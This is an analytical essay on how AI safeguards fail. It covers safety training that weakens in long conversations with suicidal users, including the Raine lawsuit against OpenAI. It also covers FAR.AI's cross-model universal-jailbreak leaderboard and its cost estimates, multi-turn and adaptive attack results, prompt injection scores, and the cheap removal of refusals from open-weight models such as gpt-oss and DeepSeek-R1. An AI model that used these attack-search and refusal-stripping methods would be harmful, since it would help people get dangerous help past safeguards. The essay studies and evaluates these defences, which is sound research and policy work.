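Like repeated tries at a jailbreak, a long conversation offers more chances for something to go wrong, even if the safeguards stay equally good throughout. OpenAI disclosed something worse than this, namely that the chance of a bad reply can itself rise. Suppose each reply to a person in crisis has a 0.1% chance of being harmful for the first 500 replies and a 1% chance for the next 500 (both figures are invented). Instead of the 63% that a steady 0.1% would give over 1,000 replies, the chance of at least one harmful reply would be

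$$1 - 0.999^{500} \times 0.99^{500} \approx 99.6\%.$$

OpenAI didn't explain in detail why its safety training degrades, but the way language models work suggests a likely reason. A model produces each reply by predicting what should follow all the text before it, and safety training adjusts those predictions using example conversations. If most of the examples are short, the model learns how to respond to alarming messages near the start of a conversation. When such a message comes three hundred messages into a friendly exchange, the preceding text looks very different from the examples, and the model may not respond as it was trained to.

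The conversation also works as a kind of training. Models pick up patterns from the text they are given, which is how they can match a user's style without being retrained. A long and increasingly dark exchange contains hundreds of examples of how the conversation goes. Any small concession the model has already made is among them, and makes another concession more likely.

Models can also take in only a limited amount of text at once. In a very long conversation, the earliest messages may drop out or be reduced to a summary, possibly including the one in which the user first mentioned being in danger. A memory feature could cause a similar problem if it kept a user's interests and tone but lost the warning signs.

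Classifiers also have trouble with gradual change. A classifier that evaluates one message at a time may miss rising risk, because each message is only slightly worse than the last. Evaluating the whole conversation helps, but the classifier then needs long examples to train on. Realistic examples are hard to get, since long conversations with people in crisis are rare and very private.

### The Raines' case and OpenAI's answer

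Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later discussed suicidal thoughts with it. His parents allege that it encouraged him to take his own life and gave him instructions.

The parents also allege that OpenAI could have intervened by stopping dangerous conversations and flagging messages for human review, a claim quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They say OpenAI used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. In its August post, OpenAI said human reviewers looked at cases where users were planning to harm others. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

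The parents' *First Amended Complaint* accuses OpenAI of selling a defectively designed product and of failing to warn people about it. The complaint makes both claims under negligence and under strict liability, which can make a manufacturer liable even if it took reasonable care. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the Raines argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

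The long-conversation weakness is relevant to both claims. Someone who sees ChatGPT recommend a crisis line in its first reply would probably expect it to be at least as careful later. The failure-to-warn claim depends largely on when OpenAI knew about the weakness. In a post published four months after Adam's death, OpenAI wrote that it had learned of the weakness "over time", without giving dates. If it already knew in April, the post helps the parents' case considerably.

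OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's claims that ChatGPT directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he told the chatbot he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. OpenAI also claims that he described asking people around him for help and being ignored.

Each side can use the figure of 100 referrals. It suggests that the safeguards often worked, but also that the system repeatedly detected the danger, which supports the parents' argument that OpenAI could have done more than repeat the advice. It is also consistent with the pattern OpenAI described in August, in which good replies come first and a bad one comes later. Choosing between these readings requires knowing what ChatGPT wrote between the referrals. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT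 is to blame for his suicide*, OpenAI says the parents quoted the chats selectively, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal. Outsiders therefore can't check either account.

In February 2026, a judge combined the case with eleven others for joint management and paused them all until a trial judge took over. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) treats the order as a sign that claims about AI harms have grown from isolated complaints into large-scale product litigation.

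*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) reports that there were 33 coordinated lawsuits by December 1, 2026, now before Judge Ethan Schulman. The two sides were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would put it outside the strict rules of product liability.

### Whether OpenAI can blame a user for a weakness it has published

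OpenAI makes its misuse argument conditionally. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes its opening words, "To the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed to this tragic event". OpenAI then attributes the harm, "in whole or in part", to Adam's misuse or unforeseeable use of ChatGPT. So its main position is that ChatGPT didn't cause the death, and it argues misuse in case the court disagrees.

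ChatGPT's terms of use forbid teenagers from using it without a parent's or guardian's consent. They also forbid bypassing protective measures and using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, according to *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*. OpenAI also cites a clause telling users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of factual information, and it invokes Section 230, a US law that protects online services from liability for content that other people provide.

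A developer can generally publish a weakness in its safeguards and still blame the person who exploits it without contradicting itself. Anthropic's disclosure that its safeguards had failed to stop an extortionist did not excuse the extortion. But those safeguards were meant to protect other people from the user, while ChatGPT's self-harm safeguards are meant to protect the user, who may be in no state to follow the rules during a crisis. If breaking the rules moved all the responsibility to that user, the people the safeguards were built for would have the least legal protection.

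The argument about bypassing safeguards also depends on how a safeguard failed. In OpenAI's own example from August, a user says they are suicidal and keeps talking, and the model eventually gives a bad answer. That user hasn't tricked the model or bypassed anything. OpenAI's argument is stronger when someone repeatedly deceives the model to get an answer. A long conversation can contain both kinds of exchange, so a court would have to look at particular replies. Even when a user did deceive the model, a weakness caused by the conversation's length could explain why a deception that failed early on worked later.

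OpenAI's terms prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm, but the company trained its models to respond to suicidal users from early 2023, so it clearly expected such users. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, makes a version of this point in Carrier Management (2025), where he says OpenAI is arguing that Adam broke the terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act."

This matters legally because a manufacturer usually can't escape liability by pointing to misuse it should have foreseen. The August post is weak evidence of what OpenAI foresaw in April, because it came later. The training that began in 2023 is much better evidence.

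OpenAI can still reasonably reply that it could expect some users to be suicidal without foreseeing every way a determined person might mislead the model. A California jury can also divide responsibility between the parties. If developers were held responsible for every successful deception, they might stop their models from discussing distress at all, and people who find those conversations helpful would lose them. These are reasons to share responsibility, but neither they nor a breach of the terms shows that the safeguards were good enough.

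The families also dispute that a conversation's length is simply the user's choice. In the filing that asked the court to coordinate the cases, lawyers for seven other sets of plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to build dependency through a memory for intimate details, human-like warmth, flattery and a tendency to keep conversations going. If this is true, OpenAI encouraged the long conversations in which its safeguards are least reliable. OpenAI said in August that it doesn't aim to hold people's attention.

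The combination of publishing a weakness and then defending a lawsuit about it also gives other developers a reason to write less down.

### A harm outside the safety framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't really cover safeguards that weaken in long conversations. Its capability thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI could follow the framework fully and still release a model that handles long conversations with suicidal users badly.

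Safety frameworks don't cover this kind of harm partly because it would reach people one at a time, and the frameworks focus on single capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. The total could still be large. OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If long conversations contributed to grave harm for one in 100,000 of them (an invented rate), that would be 7,000 people.

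Capability is also a poor trigger here. A model doesn't need expert knowledge to encourage someone's despair, and a more capable model may well handle the conversation better. A useful threshold would instead be based on how reliably the model behaves. For example, a model could be released only if its failure rate in conversations of several hundred messages did not exceed a set maximum.

As with the Claude Code intrusions, a defender could reply that frameworks exist to prevent catastrophes. It is sensible to leave other harms to a developer's ordinary policies, since a framework that covered every harm might give less attention to the worst ones. But those policies may not specify which test result would stop a release. In its August post, OpenAI promised improvements but did not set a level of reliability it had to reach.

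State governments have turned to other laws. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following Florida in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, and that some of the complaints describe its guardrails as easy to circumvent. Because these cases concern what OpenAI told customers, the states can win without showing that it broke its framework.

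### What OpenAI changed

After the Raines sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls, which let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and receive an alert if it determines that a teenager may be in distress. The controls can bring in someone outside the conversation who can help, but they don't make the model more reliable in long conversations. They also work only if a parent knows about the account and sets them up.

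In September 2025, OpenAI also announced plans to estimate users' ages from how they use ChatGPT and to send some sensitive conversations to slower reasoning models. Age prediction would let OpenAI apply its protections for minors without relying on teenagers to give their real age. Switching models may help if the second model is better at taking the whole conversation into account, though it still has to process the same long text. According to Thubron, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, then relaxed some of its mental-health restrictions a month later.

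OpenAI published test results for an updated GPT-5 that October. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of answers that met OpenAI's standard rose from 77% to 91% for suicide-related answers and from 50% to 97% for those about emotional dependency. External experts reviewed more than 1,800 answers, and GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer problematic ones than the older GPT-4o.

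OpenAI claims that the updated model is over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. This is less reassuring if OpenAI counted individual replies rather than whole conversations. If 95% of replies are good and failures are independent, most conversations of 20 replies contain a bad one, whereas if 95% of whole conversations go well, one in twenty goes wrong. Either failure rate would overstate the danger of ordinary use, since the test conversations were deliberately hard.

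A single figure for long conversations also can't show whether ChatGPT's safeguards still weaken as conversations get longer. OpenAI would need to publish failure rates at several lengths, such as after 10, 100 and 500 messages. A flat rate would mean OpenAI had fixed the problem it disclosed, while a rate that started lower than before but still climbed would mean the weakness remained.

One of the newer lawsuits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, after these changes. His father spoke to KQED for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026). According to The San Francisco Focal, the lawsuit alleges that Mathias's conversations with ChatGPT moved from schoolwork and faith to dark philosophy, and that the chatbot neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Even if these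 allegations are true, one case can't show how often the updated safeguards fail.

The following month, almost nine months after disclosing the weakness, OpenAI was still working on it. It announced in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that it had updated ChatGPT to recognise risk that emerges gradually.

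## Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro: where a refused user can go next

OpenAI's repairs to ChatGPT protect only people who keep using ChatGPT. If one model refuses a request, the user can take it to another company's model within minutes, so a refusal prevents little if a model of similar ability complies. The Zhipu researchers did this when they gave up on Claude Fable 5 and moved to less guarded models.

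In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models to test how much a user could gain by switching models. It found no universal jailbreaks in Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but 448 in xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### The weakest model sets the attacker's cost

Suppose $n$ models could all do what an attacker wants, and finding a reliable jailbreak for model $i$ costs $c_i$. An attacker who knows these costs pays only

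$$\min(c_1, c_2, \dots, c_n).$$

FAR.AI estimated that jailbreaking Grok 4.5 would cost about $58, compared with $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than $14,200 for the other two models. Even if Anthropic made Fable 5 ten times harder to jailbreak, an attacker could still jailbreak Grok 4.5 for $58. If xAI caught up with Anthropic, the attacker could use Gemini 3.1 Pro for $278. The lowest cost would reach the thousands only if Google also strengthened its safeguards.

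This reasoning assumes that the models are equally good at the task. A refusal from the most capable model still prevents harm if no other model can do the task, as with the browser attack that GPT-6 Astra managed and Sol could not.

Attackers also don't know in advance what it will take to get past each model's safeguards. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a race in which the attacker tries one model after another until one complies, the attacker gives up, or someone notices. Each refusal therefore helps even if the attacker moves on, because it's another chance to catch them. But the next developer won't know about the refusal unless the two companies share information.

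### How FAR.AI ran the test

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories, forums and social media. FAR.AI rewrote most of them because developers tend to block the exact prompts that circulate widely. It then drew 1,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 from techniques that tend to work.

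The test had 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions chosen because they had little or no legitimate use, and the other half openly stated a harmful purpose.

Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI screened the attacks first. An attack went forward in a domain if it worked on at least half of 8 requests, and then on at least half of another 24. FAR.AI then ran the attacks that passed both rounds on all 72 requests. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the requests in at least one domain.

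| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

More than three in four of the red-teamer's attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with about one in 16 random attacks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, nearly half of the red-teamer's attacks were, compared with about one in 56 random ones. The red-teamer hadn't tailored the attacks to either model, so someone who did would probably succeed more often.

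Expertise seems to have made the attacks stronger without revealing new kinds of weakness. On Grok and Gemini, random attacks and the expert's attacks mostly did well in the same domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93. So when a low-effort random search does find a weakness, the result is a good guide to where an expert should look.

### How far to trust the counts

Automated graders decided whether each answer was compliant, relevant and sufficiently detailed. To check them, FAR.AI staff labelled 600 answers by hand. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes, which is far too few to explain the difference between zero and 448. They also missed 23.6% of the real successes, which makes the test stricter than it looks. If a method truly works on a share $t$ of requests and the errors fall evenly, the graders will record a success rate of

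$$0.764\,t + 0.023\,(1 - t).$$

For this to reach 75%, $t$ has to be about 98%, so FAR.AI may have missed some universal jailbreaks, including in the two models where it found none.

The graders missed the most successes in biology, about a third. If those errors were spread evenly, a biological jailbreak that worked every time would score only about 67% and fail the test. FAR.AI recorded ten universal jailbreaks in biology on the older Grok 4.3, so the errors can't have been that even. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cyber, where the graders missed only 11.4% of successes.

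The red-teamer's attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. That could be a real improvement, since xAI has concentrated its filters on biology and chemistry. But in each of the other four domains, including chemistry, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

In FAR.AI's full report, $58 is the average cost of finding an attack on Grok 4.5 that is universal in at least one domain, and the attacks from the random search tended to work in only one domain. This doesn't support FAR.AI's claim in its launch post that $58 was enough to get harmful information from the model "across every domain we tested".

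### What the dollar figure measures

The figure describes an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit and tries random combinations until one turns out to be universal. If testing a combination costs $k$ and a share $p$ of them work, the average cost is

$$\frac{k}{p}.$$

For Grok 4.5, $p$ is 63 in 1,000, so the attacker tests about 16 combinations at roughly $3.65 each. This is a rough check because FAR.AI's calculation also corrects for attacks that largely duplicate one another.

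Nobody knows $p$ for Fable 5 and Sol. If 3 in 1,000 random combinations worked, the chance that 1,000 of them would all fail would be $0.997^{1000}$, or about 5%. The true share is therefore probably lower than 3 in 1,000, but it could be one in a thousand, one in a million or zero. The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound of this general kind. If FAR.AI had run twice as many attacks and still found nothing, the bound would have gone up without either model becoming safer. The "hundredfold gap" between the models therefore depends partly on how many attacks FAR.AI ran.

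An attacker without the toolkit would have to build one, which would cost much more than $58, but someone who copies a working jailbreak from a friend pays nothing. Timm and colleagues accept that the figures are useful for comparing models but not as absolute prices.

The search also gives the developer's monitoring many chances to detect it, because testing 16 combinations on the 40 requests in FAR.AI's first screening round means sending 640 dangerous requests.

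The dollar figure doesn't measure how much damage the answers could do, either. FAR.AI checked that the answers were specific and on topic, but not that they were correct. Some earlier research found that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work suggesting that this effect disappears as models become more capable.

### Why AISI could break a model that FAR.AI could not

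AISI broke both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, while FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks produced no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

These results are compatible because the tests were very different. FAR.AI fixed its 1,500 attacks in advance and didn't adapt them to the model's responses. It left out methods that search for a weakness by repeatedly querying the target, because running them across so many attacks and requests would have been too expensive. AISI's experts could revise each attempt after seeing how the last one failed, and OpenAI gave them unusually detailed feedback. AISI's jailbreaks also covered long agentic tasks, whereas FAR.AI tested only chat.

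Adaptation also made a large difference in other tests. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models from 0 to 100 on how well they resist jailbreaks. Claude 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 scored about 95 or higher on two sets of direct attacks. Under an attack that adapts to the model's replies, Claude 4.5 still scored 96, but GPT-5 fell to 75, Grok 4.1 to 38 and Gemini 3 to 20.

*Proprietary Problems* (2026), by the networking company Cisco, compares single-prompt attacks with longer conversations on 15 models and concludes that single-prompt benchmarks understate the risk from persistent attackers. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) gives the success rates. The rate for Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% on single prompts to 73% in longer conversations. In longer conversations, the rate was 88% for Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode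 off and roughly half that with reasoning on, nearly 25% for GPT-5.4, and 11% to 16% for the Claude models. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate, about 8%, although it had done relatively badly on single prompts.

Developers' safeguards differ, but none stops every attempt by a user who adapts. Cisco's researchers also got potentially dangerous biology answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns, according to Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which cites a Wall Street Journal investigation.

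Unskilled attackers gain the most from switching models, because they can get past Grok's safeguards with a ready-made method but would probably fail against Sol's. A skilled attacker may not need to switch. Some of the frameworks' capability thresholds concern help for novices, so a leaderboard of simple attacks is more relevant to the frameworks than it might appear.

### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI turned its test into a proposed rule, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets version 1.0 if no known or easily discovered attack built from the listed techniques can reliably get dangerous help in the five domains. FAR.AI argues that any leading developer can meet the standard because others have already publicly described the necessary defences and deployed them. FAR.AI recommends monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activity, filtering requests and answers independently,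 training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and testing techniques in combination.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge safeguards or compare them across models. FAR.AI suggests that governments could buy only models that meet its standard, or use the standard to decide which models need closer testing.

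FAR.AI calls the standard a floor, and AISI's results show that the floor is low, since GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did well on FAR.AI's attacks. A developer could also pass by training a model against the listed techniques, without making the model much harder to attack in other ways. FAR.AI plans to add new attacks, which should help, but a pass will always be weaker evidence than a failure.

FAR.AI writes in the launch post that "all of this is fixable," which is probably true, but the fixes may take time. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards they tested to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement, so a company that starts late may release several models before it catches up.

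### xAI's promise of fewer than one answer in twenty

xAI, which now also trades as SpaceXAI, used to have one of the few numerical safeguard criteria in the industry. In the framework it last updated on December 30, xAI (2025) made release depend on the model answering fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries". The queries came from an internal set of biology and chemistry questions that xAI had developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio. Cyberattacks were outside the criterion. xAI relied on its basic refusal policy for those, because outside assessments had found its models less capable than a human professional.

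The framework didn't specify whether the queries had to include a jailbreak. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives some idea of how xAI measures refusals more generally. The company used an internal set of single-message requests and had a separate model judge whether Grok had helped. Grok 4.1 answered 5% to 7% of the plain requests and only 0% to 2% of those with a jailbreak added. The jailbreaks were poor attacks, since they made Grok refuse more often, so the low figures are little evidence of how it would respond to better ones.

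The Grok 4.1 card also reports how often xAI's input filter missed restricted requests. When the requests included attempts to manipulate the filter, the miss rate rose from 3% to 20% in biology and from 0% to 12% in chemistry. The model can still refuse a request that the filter misses, so these rates don't show that Grok 4.1 answered more than 1 in 20 restricted requests.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the violation rate was zero on plain requests and 1% to 2% when the user tried a jailbreak. That summer, FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. These results may differ partly because xAI reports an average, while an attacker looks for the method that works best. Suppose a developer tests 100 attack methods, of which 97 never work and 3 always do. The average answer rate is 3%, which is below 1 in 20, even though the model has three universal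 jailbreaks.

The version of the framework that took effect on June 30 no longer includes the 1-in-20 criterion and requires only that xAI judge the risks "acceptable" before release (xAI, 2026). It mentions thresholds, risk tiers and safety margins but gives no values for them. The promise is now much harder for outsiders to check. The old number was a weak standard, but a regulator or journalist could at least have asked xAI for the result.

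xAI's assessment of cyber risk had also changed. The June framework describes frontier models as already able to give attackers meaningful help with developing exploits and running campaigns, and it promises refusal training, filters, monitoring and tests against both public and non-public jailbreaks. About two weeks later, FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 and found that cyber was its weakest domain, at an average of $24 per universal jailbreak. xAI didn't break its word here, since it had promised to test for jailbreaks and not to withstand any particular share of them. But it had identified the danger correctly and released a model that a cheap random search could break.

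The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticizes the updated frameworks of five companies, including xAI and Google DeepMind, for having "weak teeth" and sometimes lacking numerical thresholds. FAR.AI's result alone doesn't show that Google broke its framework. That depends on whether Gemini 3.1 Pro had crossed one of Google's capability thresholds in the relevant domain, and on which protections Google had promised at that level.

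### The companies' replies and their newer models

FAR.AI sent an unredacted report to the companies before publication so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. Neither xAI nor Google seems to have replied publicly to the findings.

xAI had set out its general position before the leaderboard appeared. In xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, the company promises not to restrict "any legitimate use case" and never to switch users silently to a weaker model. Overblocking is a real cost, as Fable 5's users found. The argument is less persuasive as an answer to FAR.AI, which chose requests that have little or no legitimate use. Specialists did disagree about some of the chemistry and explosives questions, but hardly at all about the cyber ones.

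xAI released Grok 4.6 in August and cites an outside test of it by LatchBio, a company that makes software for biological research. LatchBio found that the model refused dangerous biology queries more reliably than any other leading system it tested, without doing worse at routine work. *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* reports that Grok 4.6 was the only model to score above 50% in every software set-up on both refusing dangerous requests and answering routine ones.

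This is good news for xAI, but it covers only biology, where Grok 4.5 had already done best in FAR.AI's test, and doesn't address the cyber problem. LatchBio also attributes the refusals mainly to the model's judgement and less to classifiers. FAR.AI recommends several independent layers of safeguards because a jailbreak that changes the model's judgement would otherwise face no further barrier.

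There are newer figures for Google. The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to break AI models, and uses the attacks to test new releases. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed these chances that a single jailbreak attempt would succeed:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
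| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |

The gap between Google and OpenAI looks much smaller in Gray Swan's results than on FAR.AI's leaderboard, but the two sets of results can't be compared directly. Gray Swan measures how often individual attempts succeed, including multi-turn conversations, while FAR.AI counted methods that unlock most of a domain. A model could resist most attempts and still have a universal jailbreak that few people have found.

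Small differences in the success rate per attempt also matter less to a persistent user. If attempts were independent, ten attempts at getting chemical-weapons help would succeed at least once about 44% of the time on Gemini 4 Neon and 13% on GPT-6.2 Astra. After 100 attempts, the chances would be over 99% and about 76%. But most people seem to be bad at breaking safeguards. Gray Swan reports that only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants in its competition managed even one break.

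The tracker separately measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in a document, web page or message that an AI system reads. iAfrica reports that attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, the best result of any model, with Anthropic's models close behind. This is a reason to trust Gemini 4 Argon with one's email. But the user is usually the victim of a prompt injection and the attacker in a jailbreak, so the score has no direct bearing on whether someone whom Claude has refused could get help from Gemini.

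## gpt-oss, DeepSeek and other open-weight models: safeguards the user can remove

Someone who switches from Claude to Grok or Gemini is still using a service whose operator can block requests and ban accounts. An open-weight model lets users avoid these controls, because anyone can download its trained parameters, or weights, and run or alter them privately. OpenAI and DeepSeek have each published tests of their own open-weight models with safeguards removed, and in both the model's built-in refusals offered little protection.

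### What a download removes

Refusal training is the only usual safeguard that comes with a downloaded model, because it changes the weights themselves, and it works until someone alters the model. The others, such as classifiers and account bans, stay on the developer's servers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that the developer also permanently loses the ability to improve the safeguards later or withdraw the model.

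Anthropic could fix the Amazon bypass of Fable 5 before describing it. If the same weakness turns up in an open-weight model, every existing copy keeps it. The developer can release a corrected version, but attackers have no reason to download it.

A company that hosts someone else's open-weight model can add its own classifiers and bans. These restrict only that company's customers, and a customer they block can still run the model privately if they have the hardware.

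Removing the refusals has also become easy. The Financial Times removed them from a Meta model in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) counted over 6,000 models altered by one popular method on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, up from about 600 in 2024. The maker of one removal tool told the Financial Times that people had used it to create more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total.

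These counts measure how easy such models are to get. They include many versions of the same few originals, and many of the people downloading them are presumably novelists, security researchers or users tired of refusals. Nobody can say what share of them are malicious, because the developers can't see how people use the copies. Anthropic and OpenAI base their threat reports on monitoring their own services, so nobody can produce an equivalent report for a model that people run at home.

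### gpt-oss and the worst-case test

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's two main questions before the release were whether attackers could train the larger model to reach the High threshold in its safety framework, for biology and chemistry or for cyber, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

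In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI took the role of an attacker misusing an open-weight model. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills, millions of dollars' worth of computing time and OpenAI's own training methods, but not the means to build such a model from scratch.

OpenAI's researchers first trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests, and its refusals fell to nearly zero while its general abilities held up. They then tried to make it as dangerous as possible. For biology, they trained it on expert material and on using a web browser, and for cybersecurity, on 264 hacking exercises.

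In biology, the altered model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one test and lower on the rest. OpenAI had rated o3, a closed model, below High. The altered model beat a rough expert baseline on long written questions about creating biological threats, but it did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the altered model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than a version of DeepSeek-R1 that could search the web.

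The cyber training hardly helped. Neither the altered model nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly or giving up on good ideas too early. The original gpt-oss had never refused any of the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove here either.

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High even after this treatment, and OpenAI released it.

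This was the right thing to test. OpenAI can still release a hosted model that crosses the High threshold by adding classifiers and bans, as it did with GPT-5.6. Most of those safeguards disappear with an open-weight model, so safety depends almost entirely on the capability threshold. The developer therefore has to measure the model an attacker could make from the weights, rather than the version it publishes.

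The comparison with other open models was also fairly conservative. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss extra training and tools but left the other models unmodified, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already get from those models.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, so the test could still have missed something. They also estimated that the model would solve 75% of professional-level hacking exercises if it had 367 tries at each. That many attempts on a live network would probably get noticed, but an attacker searching public code for flaws on a private computer can make as many attempts as the budget allows, and no developer can stop them with a ban.

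Another limit is that OpenAI ran the test once, while the release is permanent. In a few years, better training methods might get more capability out of the same weights. This probably doesn't matter for gpt-oss, since stronger open models are now available, but it would matter for a model that had scored just below the threshold.

### DeepSeek-R1 with and without its outer controls

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, offers its R1 model as a service and also publishes the weights. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper published in Nature that September, includes safety tests of the model with and without the company's "risk control system". That system flags conversations containing sensitive terms and uses another DeepSeek model to judge whether to withdraw the answer.

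DeepSeek's researchers wrote 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English covering 28 kinds of harm. They then combined the questions at random with a collection of 2,232 jailbreak prompts. These are the shares of answers that an automated judge rated unsafe:

| Model | Plain questions | Questions with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with outer controls | 8.5% | 4.3% |
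| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with outer controls | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (open-weight) | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

The outer controls eliminated about 95% of R1's unsafe answers to jailbroken questions, mostly by refusing the request. With the controls on, adding a jailbreak made an unsafe answer less likely, as it did for Grok 4.1, presumably because the jailbreak text looks suspicious. The outer controls therefore provided almost all the protection on DeepSeek's service, but they aren't included in the download.

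The 85.9% figure covers questions about discrimination, gambling and family ethics as well as violence and cybercrime, so it doesn't show how often R1 would help with a weapon. Ordinary jailbreaks were enough to get this result from the unmodified model, and someone who removed its refusals wouldn't have needed them.

*DeepSeek-R1* attributes the weakness of open models in general to the missing controls, and names DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models. The results support this for R1 but not really for Qwen, which gave unsafe answers about as often as GPT-4o. V3, which was built on the same base model as R1, also performed much better than R1. Refusal training alone can evidently be much stronger than it was in R1, at least against attackers who leave the weights unchanged.

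The paper recommends that anyone who builds a service on R1 add similar controls. A company with a reputation to protect may well follow this advice, but a person who downloads R1 to misuse it won't.

### Safeguards meant to stay in the weights

Developers can't enforce safeguards outside the model once users run it themselves, so researchers have tried two main ways to make the safeguards inside it harder to remove. Removal-resistant training is meant to make the model hard to retrain for harmful tasks. Filtering leaves dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

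Filtering dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising in principle than training a model to refuse. An attacker can undo refusals, but teaching a model material it never learned takes data and expertise.

OpenAI's evidence on filtering is discouraging. The company filtered gpt-oss's training data for dangerous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't cut in this way. Once both models had stopped refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so cutting the data had no clear effect.

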